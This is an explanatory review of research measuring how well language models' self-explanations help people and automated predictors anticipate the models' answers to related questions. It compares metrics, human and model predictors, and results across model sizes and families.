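# How well language models' explanations predict their behaviour: the effects of model size, alignment training and task

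## What it means to predict a model from its explanation

People often read a large language model's explanations of its answers to learn how it will behave. Suppose someone asks a model whether eagles can fly, and it answers yes and explains that all birds can fly. A reader will now expect it to answer yes for penguins as well. If it does, the explanation has helped the reader predict the model correctly, even though the explanation is false. If it answers no, the explanation has misled the reader about the model. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets someone predict the model's answers to related questions.

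Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. They use two kinds of test from earlier work by Doshi-Velez and Kim. In forward simulation, a person sees an input with an explanation and predicts the model's output for that input. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees the input, the output and the explanation, and predicts the output for an altered input. Forward simulation works badly with written explanations because they tend to reveal the model's output. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, estimated that even human-written explanations did so about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. This is much less of a problem in counterfactual simulation, because the person predicts the output for a different input from the one explained.

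### The test, step by step

The procedure has four steps:

1. The explained model, meaning the one whose explanations are on trial, receives a question and returns an answer and an explanation.
2. The experimenters collect counterfactuals, which are questions related to the original one.
3. A predictor, either a person or another language model, reads the question, the answer and the explanation, and guesses how the explained model will answer each counterfactual.
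4. The experimenters put the counterfactuals to the explained model and compare its real answers with the guesses.

(Some papers call the explained model the "reference model" and the predictor a "judge" or "simulator".)

Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. It answered yes, explaining that a BLT contains bacon and that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, seldom eat pork. A reader of this explanation would expect GPT-4 to also answer yes when asked whether pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca, but it answered no.

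Step 3 needs rules because readers differ in how much they infer from an explanation. One model explained why a monkey would not outlive a human by giving the average lifespan of each. Some annotators thought this showed how the model would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?", since its method was evidently to compare lifespans. Others disagreed, since the explanation gives no lifespan for turtles or sharks. Chen and colleagues therefore made the task one of logical entailment, which means deciding whether the question, answer and explanation, combined with ordinary common knowledge, imply an answer to the counterfactual. For example, the explanation "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can use chopsticks, because pigs are omnivores. If the explanation is instead "Omnivores can eat meat", it doesn't imply an answer about pigs and chopsticks, so that counterfactual counts as unpredictable.

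The predictor also has to reason from the model's explanation even when the explanation is wrong. In one worked example from their instructions, the explanation gives an elephant's weight as about one pound, so the right guess is that the model will answer that an elephant can't defeat a tiger.

Step 2 is more contentious. Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write the counterfactuals, ten for each explanation on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take several facts to answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that questions written this way can test the wrong thing. In their example, the explanation compares the weight of a hummingbird with that of a pea, and the counterfactual question is whether a pea would balance a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, the predictor has to know how much the model thinks a dollar bill weighs,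 which the explanation doesn't indicate. A wrong prediction may then be due to the predictor not knowing the model's beliefs rather than to a fault in the explanation.

Mayne and colleagues mostly draw their counterfactuals from real records instead. The explained model might read a description of an employee and judge whether she will leave the company soon. The counterfactual is another employee from the same dataset who differs in at most two listed features, such as sex and level of education. This keeps the second case realistic and close to the first, but it allows only a narrower kind of question.

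### Precision, gain and normalized gain

Chen and colleagues score explanations by simulation precision. Among the counterfactuals for which the explanation implies an answer, this is the share on which the model gives that answer:

simulation precision = correct guesses ÷ predictable counterfactuals

In a hypothetical example, an explanation comes with ten counterfactuals. The reader can infer an answer to six of them from the explanation, and the model gives the expected answer on five of those six. Precision is 5 ÷ 6, or 83%. This calculation leaves out the four unpredictable counterfactuals, so an explanation can score well even if it applies to only a narrow range of cases. For this reason the same authors also report generality, which is one minus the average similarity between pairs of predictable counterfactuals.

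An explanation can have a precision of 83% without helping the predictor. To check whether it helped, researchers can give the predictor only the original question, the model's answer and the six counterfactuals. If the predictor still guesses five correctly, the explanation contributed nothing. If it guesses only three correctly, as expected from chance on yes/no questions, the explanation accounts for two of the five correct guesses, though precision with the explanation is 83% in both cases.

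A predictor might do well without seeing the model's explanation. A capable model is usually right, so a predictor that knows the facts can usually match its answers by giving the true ones. A small change to a question also often leaves the model's answer unchanged, so repeating its first answer often works. Hase and Bansal guarded against guessing from the facts by balancing their test items between cases the model got right and cases it got wrong. Their participants, trained undergraduates, still correctly predicted about 63% of answers in the counterfactual test before seeing any explanation.

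The remedy is to run the prediction twice. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, write the two runs as P(x, y, x′) and P(x, y, e, x′). Here P is the predictor, x the original input, y the model's answer to it, x′ the counterfactual and e the explanation. Only e differs between the runs, so any change in accuracy comes from it. The difference is the simulatability gain:

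simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Hase and Bansal had already compared predictions made with explanations to a baseline made without them, which they said no earlier evaluation had done. Hase and colleagues then applied the comparison to explanations written in ordinary language. Because they used forward simulation, they also had to deal with explanations that leaked the answer. They split the items by whether a predictor could recover the answer from the explanation alone, computed the gain within each group, and averaged the two gains.

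A raw gain has its own weakness. A predictor that is already right 85% of the time cannot gain more than 15 points, however good the explanation. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran into this ceiling with two automated predictors of different strength. On one set of counterfactuals the stronger predictor was right 62.7% of the time before it read any explanation, against 40.5% for the weaker, and explanations then helped the stronger one much less. Mayne and colleagues correct for the ceiling by dividing the gain by the largest gain possible. The result is the normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

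NSG = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

An NSG of 1 means that the explanations make prediction perfect, and an NSG of 0 means that they do not help at all. Below 0 they mislead, and the predictor would have done better not to read them. Between 0 and 1, NSG is the share of the predictor's mistakes that the explanations remove, net of any new mistakes they cause. Some more invented numbers show how the two measures behave:

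| Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 79% | 9 points | 9 ÷ 30 = 30% |
| 85% | 88% | 3 points | 3 ÷ 15 = 20% |
| 90% | 93% | 3 points | 3 ÷ 10 = 30% |
| 70% | 64% | −6 points | −6 ÷ 30 = −20% |

The rise from 70% to 79% is three times as large as the rise from 85% to 88% in percentage points, but only one and a half times as large on NSG. It equals the rise from 90% to 93% on NSG, though that rise is a third of the size in points. So one model's explanations can be more helpful than another's on one measure but not on the other. NSG is also more sensitive to small errors when the baseline is high. A one-point error in the accuracy with explanations moves NSG by 20 points at a baseline of 95%, but by only about three at a baseline of 70%.

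Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models. Their predictors averaged between 64% and 75% accuracy without explanations and between 70% and 82% with them, so most of the accuracy did not depend on the explanations. These figures are not comparable with a precision score, because the predictors had to guess on every counterfactual, while precision excludes those on which the explanation implies nothing.

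### Plausibility, faithfulness and accuracy

Plausibility is how correct and coherent people judge an explanation to be. Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation between plausibility and precision. The Casablanca explanation, for example, is plausible but leads people to expect the wrong answer from GPT-4 on the next question. People can also predict a model correctly from an absurd explanation, such as "omnivores can use chopsticks", if the model goes on to say that pigs can use them.

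A more fluent explanation does not necessarily make a model's answers easier to predict. In a study of reading-comprehension questions, Hong and Roth gave the predictor the sentence from the passage that had most influenced the model's answer, presented in a fixed, clumsy template. This raised exact-match accuracy by 10 to 17 points, depending on the model. When a language model rewrote the selected evidence as a more fluent explanation, the gain was only about 2 points.

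Faithfulness is harder to define. An explanation is generally considered faithful if it reports what determined the answer, but researchers test for this in several ways. Chen and colleagues treat simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor must be human. A printout of all the numbers inside a model would be perfectly faithful, but a reader couldn't use it to predict the model's answers. An explanation can also help a reader predict a model without being faithful. Suppose a model decides loan applications by postcode but explains its decisions by income. Where rich and poor live in different districts, a reader who goes by income will predict most of the decisions correctly, even though the explanation names the wrong cause.

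Mayne and colleagues nonetheless offer NSG as a measure of faithfulness, arguing that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to nearby cases. To test whether any sensible text about the case might help just as much, they swapped in explanations from other models that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations did better in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG, on totals of between 30% and 36%. This is decent evidence that a model's own explanations contain something useful that other models' explanations lack, although another model could have supplied most of the benefit.

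None of the formulas use task accuracy, which is how often the explained model's answers are correct. The experimenters compare each guess with the model's answer, not with the correct answer. A model whose mistakes follow a regular pattern can therefore be entirely predictable, and a model can become more accurate without its explanations becoming more predictive.

### Kinds of explanation and stages of training

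Experiments differ in when the model writes its explanation. A post-hoc explanation is written after the answer, to justify it. A chain-of-thought explanation is reasoning that the model writes before its answer, usually because the prompt tells it to think step by step. The answer then depends on that reasoning as well as on the question, so one would expect chain-of-thought to be the better guide to the model's behaviour, as Chen and colleagues did. Mayne and colleagues varied the order at random, so their main figures combine explanations written before and after the answer.

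Newer reasoning models produce a long working text, called a reasoning trace, before they reply to the user. The reply may contain a separate and much tidier explanation. When it does, a predictor can read either the trace or the explanation.

Developers build these models in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but has not yet had the training that turns it into an assistant. Everything after that is post-training, which usually includes some or all of the following:

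- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example replies. When the examples pair instructions with good responses, people also call this instruction tuning.
- Preference training, which uses pairs of replies with a label for the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model on such judgements and then train the language model to score well with it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model on the pairs themselves.
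- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model earns a reward when a program can confirm that its answer is right, as with a maths problem or a coding test.

"Alignment training" loosely means the parts of post-training that shape how an assistant behaves, mainly SFT and preference training. RLVR is meant more to improve skill in maths and code. Preference training is a particular worry here because the people who compare replies reward explanations for their plausibility, meaning how convincing they find them.

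Three questions remain. The first is whether larger models, meaning those with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), give explanations from which their other answers are easier to predict. Comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 cannot settle this because, as Chen and colleagues note, the two may differ in much besides scale. A family such as Qwen 3, which comes in sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, gives a cleaner comparison. The second question is whether alignment training helps. Testing this requires the same model before and after each stage of training, and few developers release such checkpoints, though the makers of Olmo 3 do. The third is whether the task matters. Experimenters have used trivia questions, patient records and dilemmas about self-driving cars, and a result from one of these may not carry over to the others.

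## Studies with human readers

A model's explanations are meant for people, but having people predict its behaviour is slow and expensive, so many researchers use another language model as the predictor. Two studies used people. Chen and colleagues released theirs in July 2023 and published the final version in 2024 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They described it as the first counterfactual test of free-form explanations. In January 2026 Hong and Roth repeated much of the experiment in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* and added a condition in which the predictor sees no explanation.

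### The experiment on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 explain their answers both by chain-of-thought and post hoc, which gave four sets of explanations. Some of the tasks came from StrategyQA, which has questions like "Would a pear sink in water?" The rest came from Stanford Human Preference, a collection of posts with two replies each, and the model had to pick the reply that people preferred. A reward model makes the same kind of choice during RLHF, and any hidden bias in it can pass to the assistants trained with it.

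The same two models wrote the counterfactuals. The prompt asked for a follow-up question whose answer they could confidently guess from the explanation, but only 59% of the follow-ups on StrategyQA were predictable. Each StrategyQA explanation had ten follow-ups, so each precision score is based on about six. On the preference task, which had six follow-ups per explanation, 79% were predictable. Chen and colleagues also tried Polyjuice, an older program that alters a question without reading the explanation. On StrategyQA, its follow-ups were predictable almost as often as the models' (56%) but much less varied.

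The human predictors were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and earned roughly $18 an hour. To qualify, they had to answer at least nine of eleven exam questions correctly. Three people judged each follow-up, and they often disagreed despite the entailment rules. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.504 on StrategyQA and 0.265 on the preference task.

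GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.486 on StrategyQA and 0.296 on the preference task. It also tended to agree with them more on the follow-ups where they agreed with each other. GPT-3.5 agreed with people much less, with kappas of 0.339 and 0.058. Chen and colleagues therefore kept human predictors for StrategyQA but used GPT-4 for the preference task, so only the StrategyQA scores below come from human readers. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues later found significant agreement between a language model and people on news summaries and medical suggestions too (*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, 2025).

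Before comparing the two models, Chen and colleagues checked that precision could distinguish good explanations from bad ones. They took StrategyQA questions that the model had answered correctly and forced it to write a post-hoc explanation for the opposite answer. Precision fell from 83.4% with normal explanations to 38.2% with forced ones, which is worse than random guessing. This would be expected if the forced explanations contain claims that contradict the model's usual answers. Precision can therefore detect a gross mismatch between explanation and behaviour, but the differences between ordinary explanations are far smaller.

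### Precision scores

The table gives the simulation precision of each set of explanations.

| Task and predictor | GPT-3.5, chain-of-thought | GPT-3.5, post-hoc | GPT-4, chain-of-thought | GPT-4, post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (people) | 77.3% | 76.8% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Human preference (GPT-4) | 86.3% | 85.2% | 93.0% | 91.5% |

Averaged over the two kinds of explanation, GPT-4 scores 5.5 points higher than GPT-3.5 on StrategyQA and 6.5 points higher on the preference task. Chen and colleagues report that both differences are statistically significant. Scores are higher on the preference task, even though the models answered correctly less often there.

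Chen and colleagues call these scores low, since random guessing would score 50%. The ICML version adds a more useful comparison, with humans. Annotators explained their answers to StrategyQA questions, then answered follow-up questions written by GPT-4. The predictor's guesses matched the annotators' answers 91.5% of the time, compared with 82.8% when it used GPT-4's explanations of the same questions to predict GPT-4's answers. The predictor was therefore wrong about twice as often with GPT-4's explanations as with human ones.

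Some of that gap may not be due to the explanations. A human writer is more likely than a model to share the ordinary knowledge that the predictor uses to fill in what an explanation leaves out. Chen and colleagues accept the resulting errors because checking what the model knows for every follow-up would take too long.

They found no clear difference between chain-of-thought and post-hoc explanation, but their text and table disagree on the details. In both the 2023 and ICML versions, they write that chain-of-thought is ahead by 1.2 points on StrategyQA and behind by 1.3 on the preference task. Averaging over the two models in their table gives the reverse, with chain-of-thought behind on StrategyQA (79.2% against 80.4%) and ahead on the preference task (89.7% against 88.4%). Either the sentence or the table's column headings must be wrong. The conclusion holds either way, because the gaps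 are small and point in opposite directions on the two tasks.

### Plausible explanations are no more predictive

Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate the plausibility of each explanation. Each question had four explanations, one from each combination of model and method. The correlation between plausibility and precision across those four, averaged over all the questions, was close to zero (Pearson 0.012, Spearman 0.021).

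Noise could hide a real correlation between plausibility and precision, but it would have to be extreme to hide a strong one. People's plausibility ratings correlated with each other at only about 0.38, and a precision score based on six follow-ups is a rough estimate. Yet even if only 30% of the variation in the precision scores were real, a standard correction for both kinds of noise would leave the correlation below 0.1.

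A more serious limit is the narrow range of explanations, since all four came from capable models explaining answers they had actually given. A forced explanation for a wrong answer would probably have scored badly on both plausibility and precision, and including such cases might have produced a correlation. The finding therefore applies to choices among ordinary explanations of the same question. People make roughly the same kind of choice when they compare replies for preference training, which is why Chen and colleagues doubt that RLHF will raise precision.

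Generality, their measure of how varied the predictable follow-up questions are, was no better a guide to precision. The correlation between the two was between −0.01 and 0.05, depending on the task and how they measured similarity. So an explanation that applies to a wide range of questions is about as likely to mislead a reader as one that applies to a narrow range.

### Why GPT-4's lead is hard to interpret

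GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may differ in more than size, so the precision table can't show that larger models explain themselves better. Chen and colleagues say GPT-3.5 has 175 billion parameters but don't give a size for GPT-4.

Another problem with the preference task is that GPT-4 predicted its own answers as well as GPT-3.5's. It may be better at predicting its own, for reasons unrelated to the explanations. This advantage seems modest, because GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 was only slightly larger than on StrategyQA, where people made the predictions. But the difference between the tasks is larger as a share of errors. Predictions of GPT-4's answers were wrong about 24% less often than predictions of GPT-3.5's on StrategyQA, and about 46% less often on the preference task. Without human scores on the preference task, it is impossible to tell how much of this difference comes from GPT-4 predicting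 itself.

The design's largest gap is that every predictor saw an explanation. If GPT-4's answers are easier to predict than GPT-3.5's even without an explanation, GPT-4's explanations will score higher on precision without being more helpful.

The scores also depend on which follow-up questions the predictors saw. In the 2023 version, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that language models probably don't generate every kind of predictable question, and suggest that users and developers should decide which kinds matter for their purposes.

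### Predictions with and without an explanation

Hong and Roth addressed both of these problems. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on StrategyQA. For each question they collected one chain-of-thought and one post-hoc explanation. Predictors guessed the model's answer to each follow-up question, first without the explanation and then with it.

The human predictors were 28 volunteer university students, most of whom used language models often. They saw only GPT-4's explanations, for 50 questions with seven follow-ups each. For every follow-up, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5, guessed yes or no, and explained their reasoning in a sentence or two. Unlike Chen and colleagues' annotators, they couldn't decline to guess.

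Human readers predicted correctly 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them. Hong and Roth scored 100 questions for each of the seven kinds of follow-up, so the gain is about 14 extra correct predictions in 700. If we treat the predictions as independent, the margin of error is about five points either way, so the true effect could be zero. Hong and Roth call the improvement consistent across people and models, which is too strong for the human results, though they acknowledge that their sample was small.

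Confidence rose much more, from an average of 3.21 to 4.38. Explanations seem to have made people more confident in their predictions but not noticeably more accurate. Part of the rise may come from seeing each question a second time, since the round without explanations always came first. A better design would have included a separate group that did two rounds without explanations.

The volunteers' comments show how an explanation can help or mislead. One explanation mentioned the National School Lunch Program, which provides free or cheap lunches to eligible students, and a volunteer inferred that the model would not think lunch was guaranteed for most students. According to Hong and Roth, explanations were most useful when, as here, they contained a criterion that the reader could apply directly to the follow-up. Another explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous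 jobs, and a volunteer concluded that the model would judge police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this comment to illustrate how readers switch from a correct guess to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail that has no bearing on the model's answer.

### How the follow-up questions change the result

Three of the seven sets of follow-ups came from language models, prompted much as in Chen and colleagues' study. Hong and Roth made the other four by changing the original question in a specific way:

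- Added context puts one or two relevant facts into the question. "Is this animal a good pet?" becomes a question about a large wild tiger.
- Scalar adjustment replaces a word such as "all" with a weaker or stronger one, such as "some".
- Lexical substitution replaces the key term with a related one, so that a question about outrunning a car becomes one about a sports car.
- A presupposition flip adds an "if" clause that changes the conditions, with the aim of reversing the correct answer.

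The next table shows human accuracy alongside the share of follow-ups on which the model's answer differed from its original one. The shares cover all follow-ups of each type, not just the 50 questions that people saw.

| Type of follow-up | Model's answer changed | People, without explanation | People, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added context | 35% | 76% | 82% |
| Scalar adjustment | 40% | 82% | 84% |
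| Lexical substitution | 40% | 76% | 80% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 50% | 56% | 54% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 52% | 58% | 58% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 53% | 46% | 47% |
| Presupposition flip | 53% | 36% | 40% |

People did best on the types of follow-up question where the model most often kept its original answer. Many said they had simply expected it to answer the same way again. That approach worked well for small edits but badly for presupposition flips, where people did worse than chance. In one example, the model is asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. It answers no, explaining that pins have specific dimensions and weights, while Oscars are metal awards. The follow-up question is whether the Oscars could replace the pins if someone modified them to match the size, shape and weight of real ones. A careful reader might infer a yes, but the explanation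 also includes the objection that Oscars aren't meant to be knocked down, so it doesn't make the model's next answer clear.

Hong and Roth's volunteers scored surprisingly low on model-written follow-ups. With explanations, they correctly predicted only 54% of GPT-3.5's answers and 47% of GPT-4's. Chen and colleagues' annotators correctly predicted about 82% of GPT-4's answers on similar questions, but this excludes the 41% or so of follow-ups that they set aside as unpredictable. If they had tossed a coin on those, they would still have been right about 69% of the time overall, so the freedom to decline can't account for the whole difference. Other possible reasons are that the volunteers hadn't passed a qualifying exam and that their 50 questions may have been unusually hard.

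### Model judges gained more than people did

Hong and Roth also used two language models as predictors, GPT-3.5 Turbo as a weaker judge and GPT-4.1 as a stronger one. Both gained far more from explanations than the volunteers did:

| Predictor | Average gain from chain-of-thought | Average gain from post-hoc explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30.2 points | 31.5 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.9 points | 15.6 points |
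| People (GPT-4's explanations, both kinds together) | 2.0 points | |

As in Chen and colleagues' experiment, it made little difference whether the explanation came before or after the answer.

Much of the gap between people and judges comes from the scoring. The judges could reply that they were unable to guess, which Hong and Roth counted as wrong, and they guessed far more often when they had explanations. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions that GPT-4 had also written. Reading GPT-4's chain-of-thought explanations raised the share of questions it attempted from 57% to 91% and its overall accuracy from 48% to 81%, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 84% to 88%.

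The volunteers had to guess even when they had no idea, but the judge could decline to answer. If it had answered those questions by coin toss instead, its gain in this example would have fallen from 33 points to about 16, and the stronger judge's gain would have fallen from 15 points to about 7. Both are still larger than the human gain of one point on the same type of follow-up.

Explanations also helped people and judges most on different types of follow-up. People gained most when the follow-up added context, though that gain, six points on 100 questions, may be due to chance. With GPT-4's chain-of-thought explanations, the stronger judge's accuracy rose only from 82% to 83% on those follow-ups, but from 53% to 72% on presupposition flips.

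Explanations also made the judges less likely to assume that the model would repeat its original answer. The effect was strongest for GPT-4's explanations when that answer had been wrong. In those cases, the share of predictions that repeated the wrong answer fell by 20 to 30 percentage points on model-written follow-ups. Hong and Roth treat this as correcting a bias. But the judges' task is to predict the model's answers, and a model may well repeat a mistake, so predicting the same wrong answer is sometimes correct.

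The weaker judge's guesses matched people's about 60% of the time on the questions both had seen. The stronger judge's matched about 57% of the time, averaged over the seven types. Random guesses would match half the time. These results are much less encouraging than Chen and colleagues' kappa scores for GPT-4, but the tasks differ. Their annotators followed detailed rules to decide whether an explanation implied an answer, while the volunteers could reason however they liked. A language model may be a fair substitute for trained annotators who apply a rule but a poor one for ordinary readers.

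### GPT-4 was already easier to predict

Hong and Roth's results for the judges also help supply the baseline missing from Chen and colleagues' comparison. They report a judge's accuracy on the questions it attempts, the closest equivalent of simulation precision, both with and without explanations. The figures below are for the stronger judge, with chain-of-thought explanations and follow-ups written by GPT-4.

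| Explained model | Attempted, without explanation | Attempted, with explanation | Correct when attempted, without | Correct when attempted, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.0% | 85.9% | 73.1% | 75.7% |
| GPT-4 | 76.8% | 91.9% | 86.0% | 88.1% |

The judge predicted GPT-4 more accurately than GPT-3.5, by about 13 points without explanations and about 12 points with them. If the experiment had measured only accuracy with explanations, readers could easily have credited this lead to GPT-4's better explanations. When GPT-3.5 or Llama 3.3 wrote the follow-ups, the lead was nine or ten points without explanations and ten or eleven with them.

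GPT-4's explanations may still have been somewhat more helpful, because they also let the judge attempt more questions. If the questions it declined are again scored as coin tosses, explanations raised the judge's accuracy by about 7 points for GPT-4 and about 5 for GPT-3.5. That difference is small compared with the lead GPT-4 already had, which suggests that much of the advantage in Chen and colleagues' table would have appeared without any explanations. However, their predictors on StrategyQA were people, and Hong and Roth showed people only GPT-4's explanations, so neither study measures whether people gain more from one model's explanations than from another's.

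## Small and large models compared with automated predictors

Neither study with human readers compared different sizes of the same model. Mayne and colleagues compared sizes in an experiment published at ICML in 2026, using only language models as predictors. They tested 18 models from five families: Alibaba's Qwen 3, Google's Gemma 3 and Gemini 3, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5. Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 are open-weight, so anyone can download the models and see their parameter counts.

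### How the experiment worked

The models answered questions with two possible answers on seven tasks. Six tasks use records of individuals, from which the model predicts whether a patient has heart disease, whether a patient has diabetes, whether a patient's breast cancer returned, whether an employee will soon leave, whether an American earned more than $50,000 in 1994, or whether a bank customer took out a term deposit. The employee records are synthetic and the others are real. In the seventh task, a self-driving car's brakes have failed and the model chooses which group of people should die.

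Mayne and colleagues sorted ages, incomes and other quantities into bands, so that many records matched on most features. For each record, they looked for others that differed from it in at most two features, and kept a mix of those with the same true outcome and those with the opposite one. The car dilemmas have no fixed list of features, so they generated 15,000 scenarios and paired those with the same kinds of people in the same circumstances but in different numbers. For example, one scenario might have two men and one woman, and the other one man and two women. They used about 1,000 pairs from each task, or 7,000 in all.

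Each explained model answered each question once and gave an explanation and a list of the factors that mattered most. Five predictors then guessed the model's answer to the second question in each pair, with and without the explanation. The predictors were gpt-oss-20b (a small open model from OpenAI), GPT-5 mini, Qwen 3 32B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 3 Flash. Their instructions described the explained model as a doctor, analyst or other evaluator whose judgement might differ from their own, and told them to follow that person's reasoning. All but gpt-oss-20b were also among the 18 explained models. Gemma 3 27B seemed to favour explanations from its own family, but Mayne and colleagues consider the overall bias marginal.

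Automated predictors in general may make little use of explanations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), four language models predicted the output of small text classifiers, such as one that guesses a person's profession from a biography. Explanations improved accuracy only slightly for three of the four. On several datasets, the predictors matched the classifier more than 70% of the time without any explanation or any example of its output. They must have made many of the same mistakes as the classifier, because it had mislabelled half of the test items and a predictor that always gave the correct label would have matched it only 50% of the time.

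This is less of a problem for Mayne and colleagues, whose predictors clearly did respond to the explanations. When the explained model kept its first answer, the three open-weight predictors wrongly expected a different one in 30% to 39% of cases without the explanations and 15% to 20% with them. The tasks are also hard to solve directly. The explained models averaged between 39% and 67% correct on the six with known answers, and Poché and colleagues found that explanations helped most on their hardest dataset. A predictor that relied partly on its own judgement would still make the explanations seem less useful than they are.

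### Gains by model

The table gives the average accuracy of the five predictors and the resulting NSG. For Qwen and Gemma models, the last part of the name is the size in billions of parameters.

| Explained model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 9.1–13.0% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 66.2% | 71.5% | 15.8% | 13.6–17.8% |
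| Qwen 3 4B | 69.3% | 76.7% | 24.2% | 21.8–26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 72.2% | 80.3% | 29.2% | 26.7–31.5% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 72.9% | 82.1% | 33.9% | 31.6–36.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 33.5–37.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 15.4–19.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 34.3–39.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.6% | 81.2% | 33.7% | 31.1–36.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 32.6–37.4% |
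| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% | 30.5–35.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 72.4% | 81.8% | 34.3% | 32.0–36.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 32.3–37.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 24.3–29.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.5% | 81.8% | 33.8% | 31.2–36.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 25.6–30.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 28.1–33.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 26.1–30.7% |

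Explanations helped the predictors for every model. In the Qwen 3 family, NSG rose with every increase in size. Up to 14B, the intervals for consecutive sizes did not overlap, though the gap was very small at three of the four steps. The last rise, from 14B to 32B, was within the margin of error.

In the Gemma 3 family, NSG doubles from 1B to 4B. The three larger models' scores are too close to separate, even though the largest has nearly seven times as many parameters as the 4B model. The three GPT-5 models' scores are also too close to separate, as are the two Gemini models' scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores higher than both Haiku and Opus by more than the margin of error, although Opus is the top model in Anthropic's range.

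These intervals account for variation across questions but not across tasks or predictors. Average NSG ranged from 6% to 43% across tasks, and the average gain was about 12 points for one predictor and 5 for another. Each size is also represented by a single trained model, so a second training run at the same size might give a different score.

### Where size stops helping

Mayne and colleagues conclude that weak models give weak explanations, but that size stops mattering past a "modest capability threshold". In a summary on the forum LessWrong, Mayne, Kang and colleagues write that Qwen 3 0.6B and Gemma 3 1B score notably low, and that large models are not necessarily better than medium ones. This understates the effect of size among the Qwen models, since the 4B model still scores about ten points below the 14B.

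The two open families give the best evidence on size, although their developers may have trained some sizes slightly differently. The threshold differs between the families, with Gemma 3 levelling off by 4B and Qwen 3 improving until about 14B. At 4B, Gemma's NSG is 12 points higher than Qwen's.

Differences in capability don't explain this, at least if capability means accuracy on these tasks. Qwen 3 4B answered 57.7% of questions correctly on the six tasks with known answers, compared with 52.6% for Gemma 3 4B, but its explanations were much less helpful. Something else about how the developers trained the two models must matter. The Qwen trend also depends on letting predictors see the model's first answer. In a version of the test without that answer, the 0.6B model showed the largest gain.

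Several model families level off at a similar NSG, with the best Qwen, Gemma, GPT-5 and Claude models all between 33% and 37%. This may partly reflect a limit of the test, because an explanation of one case can't cover every way the next case might differ.

Inconsistent answers also set a limit, but a much higher one. If a model sometimes answers yes and sometimes no to the same question, even a perfect explanation won't make it fully predictable. Mayne and colleagues estimated this limit by putting the questions to Qwen 3 32B and Gemma 3 27B repeatedly and calculating how well a predictor would do if it always guessed the model's most common answer to each question. It would reach an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen and 91.0% for Gemma, more than double what their explanations achieved. These ceilings differ because some models answer more consistently than others, which is a reason not to read much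 into small differences in NSG.

The results for the proprietary models are much weaker evidence about the effect of size, because the developers don't disclose how large the models are. GPT-5.2 was also released later than GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, so differences between them could come from other improvements as well as size.

Normalization further complicates some of these comparisons. With explanations, the predictors were about equally accurate for Claude Opus 4.5 (81.4%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (81.8%). Opus has a lower NSG mainly because its answers were easier to predict without explanations. If Sonnet's answers had been equally easy to predict without explanations, and accuracy with explanations had stayed at 81.8%, Sonnet's NSG would have been 30.0% rather than 33.8%, removing most of its lead. Haiku's low score is different because the predictors were less accurate on its answers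 even with explanations.

*Self-CTRL* (2026), a study of training models to behave consistently with their explanations, had the same problem. One form of this training raised predictors' accuracy without explanations from 73.0% to 78.5%, which lowered NSG. NSG works best for comparing different explanations of the same behaviour, but models of different sizes also behave differently.

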